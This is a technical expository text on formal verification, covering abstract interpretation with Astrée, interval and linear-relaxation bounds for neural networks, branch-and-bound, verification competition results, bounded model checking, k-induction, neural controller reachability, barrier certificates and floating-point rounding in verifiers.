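The best-known success of this method in conventional software is Astrée, an analyser for C programs that a team at the École normale supérieure in Paris began building in 2001. In November 2003 Astrée proved automatically that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, contains no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or producing a number too large to store. The analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC of the time. The team then extended Astrée to the flight control software of the A380.

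The proof covers every run, of any length, on any sensor readings within the stated ranges. It covers only run-time errors, such as division by zero, so a program that calculates the wrong rudder angle could still pass.

Most of the work went into removing false alarms. Blanchet and colleagues reported in 2003 that an early version of Astrée raised about 1,200 of them on a 75,000-line program, and that they had reduced the number to 11 by finding which abstract states were too coarse and adding more precise ones. For example, a digital filter computes each output from the two before it. Intervals treat those two values as unrelated, so the bounds can grow on every pass even when the filter is stable. Astrée uses an ellipse in the plane of the two values to capture how they move together, and the analysis shows that they never leave it.

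Such additions are worthwhile because the programs Astrée analyzes are similar. They are control programs that repeat one large loop at a fixed rate, without recursion or dynamic memory allocation. The A340 proof therefore succeeded partly because of this programming style, and there is no reason to expect equally few false alarms on arbitrary C code.

### Intervals in a neural network

A feedforward network is in one respect easier to analyse than flight software, because it has no loops and so the analysis needs no widening. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights A, a vector of constants b and an activation function f, which together map an input x to f(Ax + b).

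*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin et al., 2024) states the verification problem in a standard form: given a region C of inputs and a function h that combines the network with the requirement, prove that h(x) > 0 for every x in C. In image classification, C is usually the set of images whose pixel values each differ from a given photo's by at most a small ε, and h is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If h is positive throughout C, no such change alters the network's answer. This property, *local robustness*, dominates the field partly because people can write it as a formula. Bollig points out that anyone who had a formula for which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network.

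The cheapest sound method is interval propagation. The verifier starts with an interval for each input and pushes the intervals through the layers:

1. To get the upper end of a weighted sum, take the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. For the lower end, do the reverse.
2. To pass an interval through a ReLU, apply ReLU to both ends, since ReLU never decreases.

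The controller in the running example contains the sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each unit outputs a value in [0, 1], and interval arithmetic gives the sum an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the sum equals the absolute value of x. Reaching 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it doesn't track that the two units share an input.

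The method works equally well on weights that nobody can interpret. Bollig gives a network with two inputs and three ReLU units and remarks that it isn't clear what the network computes, though on the examples given its output is close to the larger input. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the method needs about a dozen multiplications to show that the output lies between 0.07 and 2.15. The upper bound is sound, but it is nearly twice the true maximum of about 1.15.

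### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps each unit's connection to the input by bounding it with straight lines. Suppose the verifier already knows that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit just passes z on, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. In both cases the unit is *stable*, and a single line describes it exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is *unstable*, and its graph has a kink at 0. The verifier then uses two lines:

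- above, the line through the two ends of the graph, u(z − l)/(u − l);
- below, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1.

For x between −1 and 1, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). They sum to 1 for every x, so linear relaxation finds the exact maximum, whereas intervals gave an upper bound of 2.

In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output. Shi and colleagues describe the procedure as follows. Start with h written in terms of the last layer. To bound h from below, replace every unit that has a positive coefficient by its lower line and every unit that has a negative coefficient by its upper line. This gives a bound in terms of the layer before. Repeat until only the network's input remains, in the form

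h(x) ≥ A₀x + c.

If each input may differ by at most ε from its value in x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is A₀x₀ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in A₀. If this number is positive, the proof is complete. The verifier computes l and u for each hidden unit by running the same procedure with that unit as the output.

For instance, the sum above stays below 1.5 if h = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is positive. Both units have negative coefficients in h, so the verifier uses their upper lines and gets h ≥ 0.5, which proves the claim. Interval bounds give only h ≥ −0.5, which is too weak to prove it.

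We can choose the slope α, and the choice affects how tight the bound is. Setting α = 0 for both units gives the same sum a lower bound of 0, which is its true minimum. Setting α = 1 for one unit and 0 for the other gives a looser bound of −1. The leading verifiers adjust these slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of optimisation that trains networks, until the final bound stops improving.

### Limits of convex relaxation

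The upper line of an unstable ReLU forms a triangle with the steepest and flattest lower lines. This triangle is the smallest *convex* set that contains the ReLU's graph, where a convex set is one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Verifiers use convex sets because standard methods can quickly find the best point in one. But because the graph has a kink, any convex set that contains it also contains points off the graph, and some proofs work only if those points are excluded.

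If two ReLU units both receive x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But at x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows each unit to output anything from 0 to 1/2, so a verifier that relaxes the units separately can't exclude a difference of 1/2, whatever slopes it uses.

Salman and colleagues examined in 2019 how much this matters in practice. They formulated the best possible relaxation that treats each unit separately and solved it exactly for a range of image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time. Many inputs remained that no attack could break and no relaxation could certify, nearly as many as with faster, approximate versions. They concluded that this whole family of methods has a limit that better lines can't overcome. A verifier can get past it by relaxing several units jointly, which captures the fact that the two units above always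 agree, or by dividing the problem into cases.

### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound divides the problem into cases only when the first bound isn't good enough:

1. Compute a linear bound over the whole region. If h is positive, stop with a proof.
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable unit and split at 0. In one subproblem its input is at least 0 and it passes the input on. In the other its input is at most 0 and it outputs 0. The unit is now stable in both.
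3. Compute new bounds for both subproblems, and discard any where h is positive.
4. Go on splitting those that remain. If none are left, the property holds. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample as well, so a run can also end when they find one. For the two units that cancel, a single split gives the exact answer of 0 on both sides. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), splitting at 0 gives an upper bound of 1 on each side, the same as linear relaxation, because that bound was already exact.

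For ReLU networks, branch-and-bound is both sound and complete, given exact arithmetic and enough time, because each subproblem is linear once the verifier has split every unstable unit. With n unstable units, it may have to solve up to 2ⁿ subproblems. In practice, the running time depends heavily on which unit the verifier splits first, so tools estimate how much each split would improve the bound before choosing one.

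Smooth activation functions have no kink, so 0 isn't a natural place to split. Shi and colleagues calculate good splitting points in advance for each function and store them in a table. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units each, their method raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. With smooth units, no finite number of splits makes the problem exactly linear, so splitting no longer guarantees completeness.

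### The running example with g = 0.6

In the safe version of the running example, the controller outputs u = 0.6(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), and the next state is 1.5x − u. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must never exceed 2.

Interval analysis raises a false alarm after two steps. For x in [0, 1], the verifier computes that 1.5x lies in [0, 1.5] and u in [0, 0.6], so the next state lies in [−0.6, 1.5]. From there, 1.5x can reach 2.25 and the smallest possible u is 0, so the upper bound after two steps is 2.25. The false alarm comes from combining the largest x with the smallest u, although a large x always produces a large u. If the analysis continued, the upper bound would grow by half at each step, and widening would move it to infinity.

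A verifier that keeps the relation between x and u succeeds in one step. For x in [0, 1], both units are stable: the first passes x on and the second outputs 0. So u = 0.6x, and the next state is 0.9x. This lies in [0, 0.9], which is inside [0, 1], so [0, 1] is an inductive invariant. It contains the starting states and nothing above 2, which proves that the system is safe forever. The verifier analyses only one pass through the network and one step of the surroundings. With g = 0.4, the same calculation gives 1.1x, which can leave [0, 1], so the verifier correctly finds no proof.

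Intervals can also succeed if we split the input. To test the set of all x up to 1 as the invariant, we cut the part from 0 to 1 into six equal pieces. On the last piece, from 5/6 to 1, u is at least 0.5, so the next state is at most 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The other five pieces give smaller values. For negative x, 1.5x is negative and u isn't, so the next state is below 0. Seven crude calculations therefore replace one more precise calculation. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Six pieces per input make 7,776 boxes for five inputs, and far too many to check for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. This is why tools such as PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, split inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

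### How far the tools reach

The best evidence about real networks comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on the 2025 edition. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, and teams had to fix their settings before the final instances became public. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150.

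Seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, solved 2,575 instances on the regular track. Of these, 1,493 were proofs and 1,082 were counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 instances and PyRAT third with 2,092. (Not every "proof" further down the ranking was one: SobolBox relies on sampling, and its author describes its positive verdicts as unsound.)

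The total says less than it seems to, because 1,080 of the 2,575 instances came from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers. Results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
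| Image generation (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| Image classification (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |

Verification tools have become much faster. For example, when researchers first tried to verify properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each.

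The 2026 edition took place in Lisbon in July. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, thirteen tools competed and α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The increase over 2025 doesn't measure progress, because the regular track had grown from 16 benchmarks to 24. A new tool, Vibecheck, came a close second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Across all tools, the organisers counted 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished tool, accounted for 955 of them, and its author reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

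The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, help to separate the contributions of the methods. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation with optimised slopes, but it never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Some of that difference is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but most of it is probably due to the barrier that Salman and colleagues described.

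### Why the number of parameters misleads

The networks in VNN-COMP range from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The difficulty of verification depends much more on the size of the input region than on the number of parameters, so the size of VGG-16 does not by itself show that verification is approaching the scale of modern AI systems.

If the region is tiny, the input of most units hardly varies, so most of them are stable. Linear relaxation describes stable units exactly, and the verifier never has to split them. If a network has ten million units but only twenty are unstable in the region, the verifier has to check at most 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. A network with a thousand unstable units may be infeasible to verify. The VGG-16 properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528. When only one can change, the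 region is a line segment, and the 138 million parameters affect mainly how long each calculation takes. The image generators in the table have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each confined to a small range.

The generator for Relusplitter, another benchmark, takes a network and a property, and rewrites the network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable units. This makes the same property harder to verify.

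Transformers are harder still, because attention multiplies varying quantities by each other, and multiplication needs its own relaxation. The competition's vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, in two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation with a component that is easier to bound. The property concerns changes of at most 1/255 in each pixel value, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Large language models have billions of parameters, and the requirements people care about concern all the texts a user might type, a far larger region than a small box around one image.

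### Training networks that are easier to certify

In *certified training*, developers make a network easier to verify by including its provable bounds in the training objective. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that even intervals can work for this. At each training step, the computer propagates intervals from a box around each image, works out the worst combination of scores that the bounds allow, and adjusts the weights to improve that worst case. This favours weights that give tight bounds.

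Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations often train worse networks than intervals do, though one might expect the opposite. They call this the paradox of certified training. Their explanation is that the tighter bounds respond more erratically to changes in the weights, which makes them hard to optimise.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it so that interval bounds are almost exact. The proof constructs such a network but doesn't guarantee that training will find one. The same three researchers later showed that for some sets of well-separated points, interval bounds can't prove the robustness of any network with a single hidden layer.

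Certified training lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six recent networks trained with a mixture of interval bounds and ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, the best of them classifies 66.04% of test images correctly with a proof that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value alters the answer. Its ordinary accuracy is 83.54%, while networks trained only for accuracy exceed 95%. For changes of up to 8/255, which most people would still barely notice, the provable share falls to 35.49% and the ordinary accuracy to 57.19%.

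Even on these networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. Those timeouts would take almost 35 days if run one after another. Timeouts can also make comparisons between networks misleading. A wider version of the first CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified share, 60.28%, but 14.33% of its properties timed out, against 6.58% for the narrower one. Its true share could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two.

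### What "proved" and "unknown" mean

A proof about a learned component covers every input in a stated region, including any that an attacker might choose. It applies to one set of weights and one stated condition on the output, so developers need a new proof if they retrain the network. The proof guarantees nothing outside the region, and it does not show that the region corresponds to anything in the real world.

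A certified accuracy of 66% means that, for 66% of the test images, the verifier proved that the network correctly classifies the image and all nearby images within a set distance. The rate should be similar on new images only if they resemble the test images. Proving that the network classifies a particular new photo and its neighbors correctly would require running the verifier again and knowing the correct label.

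"Unknown" can mean that the relaxation was too coarse, that time ran out, or that the network violates the property and the search missed the violation. The verdict doesn't show which. In the running example, intervals give an upper bound of 2.25 after two steps both for g = 0.6, which is safe, and for g = 0.4, which is not. The user can allow more time, choose a tighter relaxation or ask about a smaller region. A failed search for counterexamples is weak evidence of safety, since Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples where standard searches tend to miss them.

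## Bounded checking and the step to unbounded time

Every violation that bounded checking reports is a real run of the model, so it avoids the false alarms that over-approximation can raise. But it covers runs only up to a stated length, whereas over-approximation covers runs of any length. Many systems have to stay safe for longer than any bound a computer can check, so researchers have found several ways to extend a bounded result to unbounded time.

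### Bounded model checking

Biere, Cimatti, Clarke and Zhu introduced *bounded model checking* in 1999. The method describes a system by three formulas:

- I(s) is true if s is a possible starting state;
- T(s, s′) is true if the system can go from s to s′ in one step;
- P(s) is true if s is safe.

For a bound of k steps, the checker makes k + 1 copies of the state, s₀ to sₖ, and joins everything into one formula:

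I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ)).

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula is true exactly when s₀ to sₖ form a run that begins in a starting state and contains at least one unsafe state. The checker passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds such values, they give the unsafe run step by step. If the solver proves that there are none, no run of the model becomes unsafe within k steps, but one could still become unsafe at step k + 1 or later.

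Only an infinite run of a system can violate a liveness property, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The 1999 method therefore looks for a loop that the system could repeat forever. The checker requires that the last state equal an earlier one and that the awaited event never happen in between.

In the unsafe version of the running example, g is 0.4. For k = 8, the formula contains the condition 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1, eight copies of the controller and its surroundings, and the condition that one of x₀ to x₈ exceeds 2. A positive x grows by 10% per step, so from x = 1 the state is about 1.95 after 7 steps and 2.14 after 8. The check passes for every bound up to 7 and finds the violation at 8. The solver may return any start above about 0.933, since x then exceeds 2 by the eighth step. An eight-step test from a random start would catch the fault only about one time in fifteen.

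No single bound is large enough for every value of g. With g = 0.499, x grows by 0.1% per step and first exceeds 2 at step 694. With g = 0.49999, it takes more than 69,000 steps. Both controllers pass a 500-step check, so passing it doesn't show that a controller is safe.

Each extra step also adds another copy of the network to the formula. Eight steps of this two-unit controller contain 16 ReLU units, with up to 65,536 patterns of active and inactive units. The solver can discard nearly all of them here because x never becomes negative, but it may not be able to discard as many with a larger network.

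### Completeness thresholds and cutoffs

A *completeness threshold* is a bound large enough that a system with no violation up to that bound has no violation at all. Every finite system has one. Take the shortest route to each state the system can reach, and let d be the length of the longest of these routes. If the system can reach an unsafe state, it can do so within d steps, so checking up to d is enough.

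Finding d is difficult. A common substitute is the length of the longest run that never repeats a state, which a solver can determine by trying longer and longer runs. This number is always large enough, but it can be far too large to use. For example, if a machine can load any value into a 32-bit register in a single step, d is 1, but its longest run without a repeated state visits all 4.3 billion values.

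No general method can compute a threshold for programs with unlimited memory. If one existed, a verifier could decide whether any program without inputs is safe by computing its threshold and checking that many steps, but this problem is undecidable. For some restricted classes of programs, however, mathematicians can prove a limit once for the whole class. Such a result is called a cutoff theorem, and the limit is often on the size of the input rather than on time.

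In *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations*, Lúcio (2026) proves a cutoff theorem for DSLTrans, a language for programs that translate one kind of design model into another, such as class diagrams into the structure of a Java program. Diagrams can be arbitrarily large, so nobody can check them all. Lúcio shows that if a transformation in a certain part of the language violates a property of a certain form, it does so on some small diagram, whose maximum size depends only on the transformation and the property.

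A simple property shows why this is plausible. Suppose every package in a diagram should produce a package declaration in Java, but one package in a huge diagram doesn't. DSLTrans rules only add elements to the output, so deleting everything else from the diagram can't make the missing declaration appear. The remaining one-package diagram therefore violates the property too.

Lúcio applied the method to 899 properties of 29 transformations. The tool proved 552, refuted 345 with concrete counterexamples and left 2 undecided when time ran out. The 345 include deliberate negative tests and properties the transformations were never meant to guarantee, so not all of them are bugs. An earlier approach, which enumerated the combinations of rules that could fire, often ran out of memory on transformations with 15 to 20 rules.

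The theorem depends on the restrictions of the language. Rules may not delete anything, may match only a limited number of elements, and may refer only to the results of earlier layers of rules. Attributes such as names and numbers must come from finite sets. Ordinary programming languages and recurrent neural networks have no such restrictions.

### k-induction

A proof by *k-induction* needs no threshold. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck described it in 2000. The verifier passes two formulas to a solver. The base formula describes a violation among the first k states of a run:

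I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ₋₁)).

The step formula describes k safe states in a row followed by an unsafe one:

P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ).

If neither formula has a solution, the system is safe forever. If it were not, some run would contain a first unsafe state. That state cannot be among the first k states, because the base formula has no solution. It also cannot come later, after at least k safe states, because the step formula has no solution.

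With k = 1, the method checks whether the safe states themselves form an inductive invariant. In the safe version of the running example (g = 0.6), they do. The starting states, from 0 to 1, all satisfy x ≤ 2. If x is between 0 and 2, the next state is 0.9x, which is at most 1.8. If x is negative, the correction u is −0.6x, so the next state is 2.1x, which is also negative. No step leads from a state with x ≤ 2 to one with x > 2, so x never exceeds 2.

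The step formula doesn't require s₀ to be a state the system can reach, so it can have solutions that never occur in practice. For example, a machine might start in state 0 and alternate between states 0 and 1. State 3 leads to state 2, which is unsafe, but no state leads to state 3. With k = 1, the solver returns the step from 3 to 2 and the proof fails. With k = 2, a solution would also need a state that leads to 3, and there is none, so the proof succeeds.

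Increasing k doesn't always help. Suppose g = 0.6 and we want to prove that x stays between −2 and 2. The claim is true because x starts between 0 and 1 and shrinks by 10% per step. But a negative x would more than double at each step. For any k, the solver can find a negative value of x so close to 0 that x stays within the limits for k states and leaves them on the next step. The proof therefore fails for every k, even though the system never reaches a negative state.

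A stronger invariant solves the problem. The set of all x from 0 to 2 contains the starting states, and for every x in the set, 0.9x is also in the set. Finding such a set takes creativity, but checking it only requires considering one step of the system, however long the system will run.

For finite systems, the verifier can make k-induction complete by requiring all the states in the step formula to be different. In the example with negative numbers, the states are already different, so the requirement wouldn't help.

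k-induction works well on much conventional software. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, report on a competition with 36,402 verification tasks for C programs. ESBMC-kind, a bounded model checker that uses k-induction, scored 18,732 of 48,413 possible points for proving programs correct and 5,232 of 12,195 for finding violations. Mopsa, which relies on abstract interpretation, did slightly better on proofs, with 20,637 points, but much worse on violations, with 1,442. This is roughly what one would expect from over-approximation.

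### Neural controllers over a finite horizon

The annual ARCH competition tests how well these ideas work when a neural network controls a physical system. In the 2026 category for neural controllers, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Differential equations describe how each system moves. In most cases the controller reads the system's state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant until the next reading.

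The tools combine a bounded horizon with over-approximation. Starting from a whole region of possible states, they repeat three steps:

1. Bound the controller's output over the current set of states, for example by linear relaxation.
2. Enclose every path the physical system could take until the next reading. Several tools use a Taylor model for this, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers its error.
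3. Use the resulting set of states as the starting set for the next reading.

If the sets meet the specification up to the horizon, the tool has proved that every run starting in the region does too. The method has the limits of both approaches, since it can raise false alarms and its proofs stop at the horizon. To show that a system is unsafe, CORA, one of the four tools, looks for a violation by simulation. Because simulations have rounding errors, it then computes a rigorous enclosure of that run.

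In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front suddenly brakes, and the following car must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds. The safe distance is 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, and that car's controller has five layers of 20 units. All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance. In another benchmark, a cart on a spring, stabilised by a rotating weight, must stay within set limits for 20 seconds. Three tools proved that it does.

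The table shows how long three of the tools took for selected proofs. The horizon and the interval between readings determine the number of readings.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Readings | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | 20 s | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 1 s | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
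| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

The navigation results show how much training affects verification. The two networks have the same size and task, but the standard one was trained on single points and the robust one on sets of states. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 pieces for the standard network and only 25 for the robust one.

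Nobody has solved the full docking benchmark. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. CORA's simulations look stable, but its computed set of states grows out of control. At the closest and fastest start in the region, the speed is about 0.396 and the limit about 0.403, so even a slight overestimate of the reachable speeds prevents a proof. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting velocities.

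Balancing a pole on a moving cart is also hard to verify, because the controller acts 500 times, once every 0.02 seconds over a 10-second horizon, and each reading can add to the error. Only CORA proved the requirement, and only after shrinking the starting region to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume. JuliaReach's only proof for the quadrotor covers a region 1% as wide as the original in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of its volume. A "verified" result therefore means little unless we know the starting region.

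The result depends just as much on the model. The specification for an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to the system's advice, but CORA and CROWN-Reach tested only two fixed strategies. For one initial climb rate, both tools proved safety when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and both found a violation when the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. In a pendulum benchmark, immrax, which models controllers as reacting continuously rather than at fixed intervals, found a violation where the other three tools had verified safety. These results are compatible because they concern different systems.

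The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand units and 12 inputs each. The set of solved instances hardly changed from 2025 to 2026, although JuliaReach became much faster on several of them.

A finite-horizon calculation can sometimes guarantee safety for unlimited time. If the computed set at some later reading lies inside the starting set, and the system's rules don't change over time, the same calculation applies again from there. The system is therefore always safe if it was safe up to that reading. The earlier one-step proof for the running example with g = 0.6 worked this way.

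### Reinforcement-learned policies and recurrent networks

In *reinforcement learning*, a computer trains a controller, called a policy, by rewarding good outcomes. Eliyahu and colleagues applied bounded model checking to such policies in 2021 with a tool called whiRL. Their three example policies chose the quality of streamed video, set the rate at which a computer sends data, and scheduled jobs on a cluster. The formula that whiRL checks contains one copy of the policy for each step and lets the network conditions vary freely within stated limits.

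Later that year, Amir, Schapira and Katz added k-induction and a partly automatic search for invariants, which allowed them to prove safety and liveness properties that earlier tools couldn't handle. A policy of this kind often receives a list of recent measurements. Most of the list only shifts by one place at each step, which limits the input sequences a solver has to consider.

A recurrent network raises the same problem even without physical surroundings, because its memory carries over from step to step. The direct approach, unrolling, turns t steps of the network into one feedforward network with t copies of every unit. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids the copies by bounding the values the memory can hold at each step.

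The paper's smallest example has one memory cell, which starts at 0. At each step, the network adds an input between −3 and 3 to the memory and applies ReLU, and the result is both the output and the new memory. The task is to show that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is that the memory at step t is at most 3(t − 1). It holds at step 1. If it holds at step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. The output is therefore at most 15 in the first five steps. Both parts of the argument need only one copy of the network, with time as an extra input.

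The tool finds such invariants automatically by trying different slopes. If it can't prove a candidate, it tries a looser bound. If it can prove the candidate but not the required property, it tries a tighter one. When several memory cells influence each other, a separate solver has to find all their slopes together, because loosening one bound can invalidate another.

Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six networks of about 220 units that identify speakers by voice. They tried to prove that small changes to an input couldn't make the runner-up speaker score higher than the original choice. The tool proved this in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%) and was inconclusive in the rest. On a smaller network with 180 steps, it took 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling failed to finish in 24 hours.

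These proofs still hold only up to a time limit, which was 2 to 20 steps in the main experiment. The bounds grow in proportion to time, whereas the actual values often level off, so the tool proved fewer cases as the limit increased. In the small example, the time limit is unavoidable because the actual output can reach 18 at step 6. A guarantee for unlimited time requires an invariant that stays the same at every step.

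### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A *barrier function* gives such an invariant. It assigns a number B(x) to each state so that:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
3. if B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 in the next state.

The states where B(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe states. For the running example with g = 0.6, B(x) = x − 2 meets all three conditions, as the proof by 1-induction showed.

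A *Lyapunov function* V shows that a system settles down. It is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step that doesn't start at the target. In the running example, V(x) = x works on the interval from 0 to 2, because each step multiplies it by 0.9. From x = 1, the state falls below 0.01 after 44 steps. A barrier function alone can't prove that a system settles down, because a system that stays at x = 1 forever also never exceeds 2.

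For a complicated system, people rarely know a suitable function in advance. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to act as B or V, then use a neural network verifier to check the conditions over the whole region of interest. If the check fails, the counterexample can be added to the training data. The proof depends only on the final check, so it doesn't require trusting the training. That check covers a single step of the controller and its surroundings, so the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of the run.

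The number of state variables limits what can be checked. The conditions must hold throughout a region, not just in a tiny box around one image, and splitting such a region into pieces quickly becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows.

Kaulen and colleagues list two benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2025 that concern certificates. The networks in cersyve have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and 2 to 6 inputs. LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, has 275 parameters and 6 inputs. Each of its queries covers a ring-shaped region where V lies between two randomly chosen values, so one successful query establishes the condition only in that ring.

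LSNC-ReLU also replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the verifier doesn't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies only to the approximate dynamics. To extend it to the original equations, someone would have to bound the approximation error and show that the certificate still holds despite it.

In 2024, Mandal, Amir and colleagues used certificates to prove that a learned controller for a simulated spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. They did this partly by dividing the task among a sequence of certificates, each easier to train and verify than a single certificate for the whole task. They trained their own controller, so their result doesn't settle the ARCH docking benchmark.

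### When a finite horizon is enough

A bounded proof is enough if the task ends within the bound. If software always cuts a language model off after 1,000 symbols, the proof only needs to cover output up to that length. Similarly, a controller that handles only the last 30 seconds of a landing needs a proof for just those 30 seconds. In both cases, something has to enforce the limit, and the proof has to cover every state in which the task can begin.

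A finite horizon is also enough if the system ends it in a state from which another guarantee holds. For cruise control, engineers could prove that the car is safe for 5 seconds after the car in front brakes, and that it then enters an inductive invariant for ordinary driving. The ARCH specification requires only the 5 seconds of safety.

If neither condition holds, a longer bound may only postpone the failure. In February 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to a rounding error in the software's timekeeping that grew as the system ran. After 8 hours, the error shifted the radar's search area by about 55 metres, which was tolerable. After about 20 hours, the radar would look in the wrong place. The battery had been running for about 100 hours. A proof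 of correct tracking for the first 8 hours would have been valid, but it would have protected the soldiers only if the crew had restarted the system at least every 8 hours.

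## Errors in the verifiers themselves

The Patriot battery failed because its software rounded numbers. Verifiers also round numbers, and they are large programs with bugs. Even if a method is sound, the tool that implements it can therefore certify an unsafe network.

### Rounding

Soundness proofs usually assume that the network calculates with real numbers. Computers use *floating point* instead, which stores each number with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 then depends on the order of the additions:

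- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0;
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A neural network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products. Graphics processors split these sums among many parallel units, and different hardware or software may split them differently. Two machines can therefore compute different outputs from the same weights and input.

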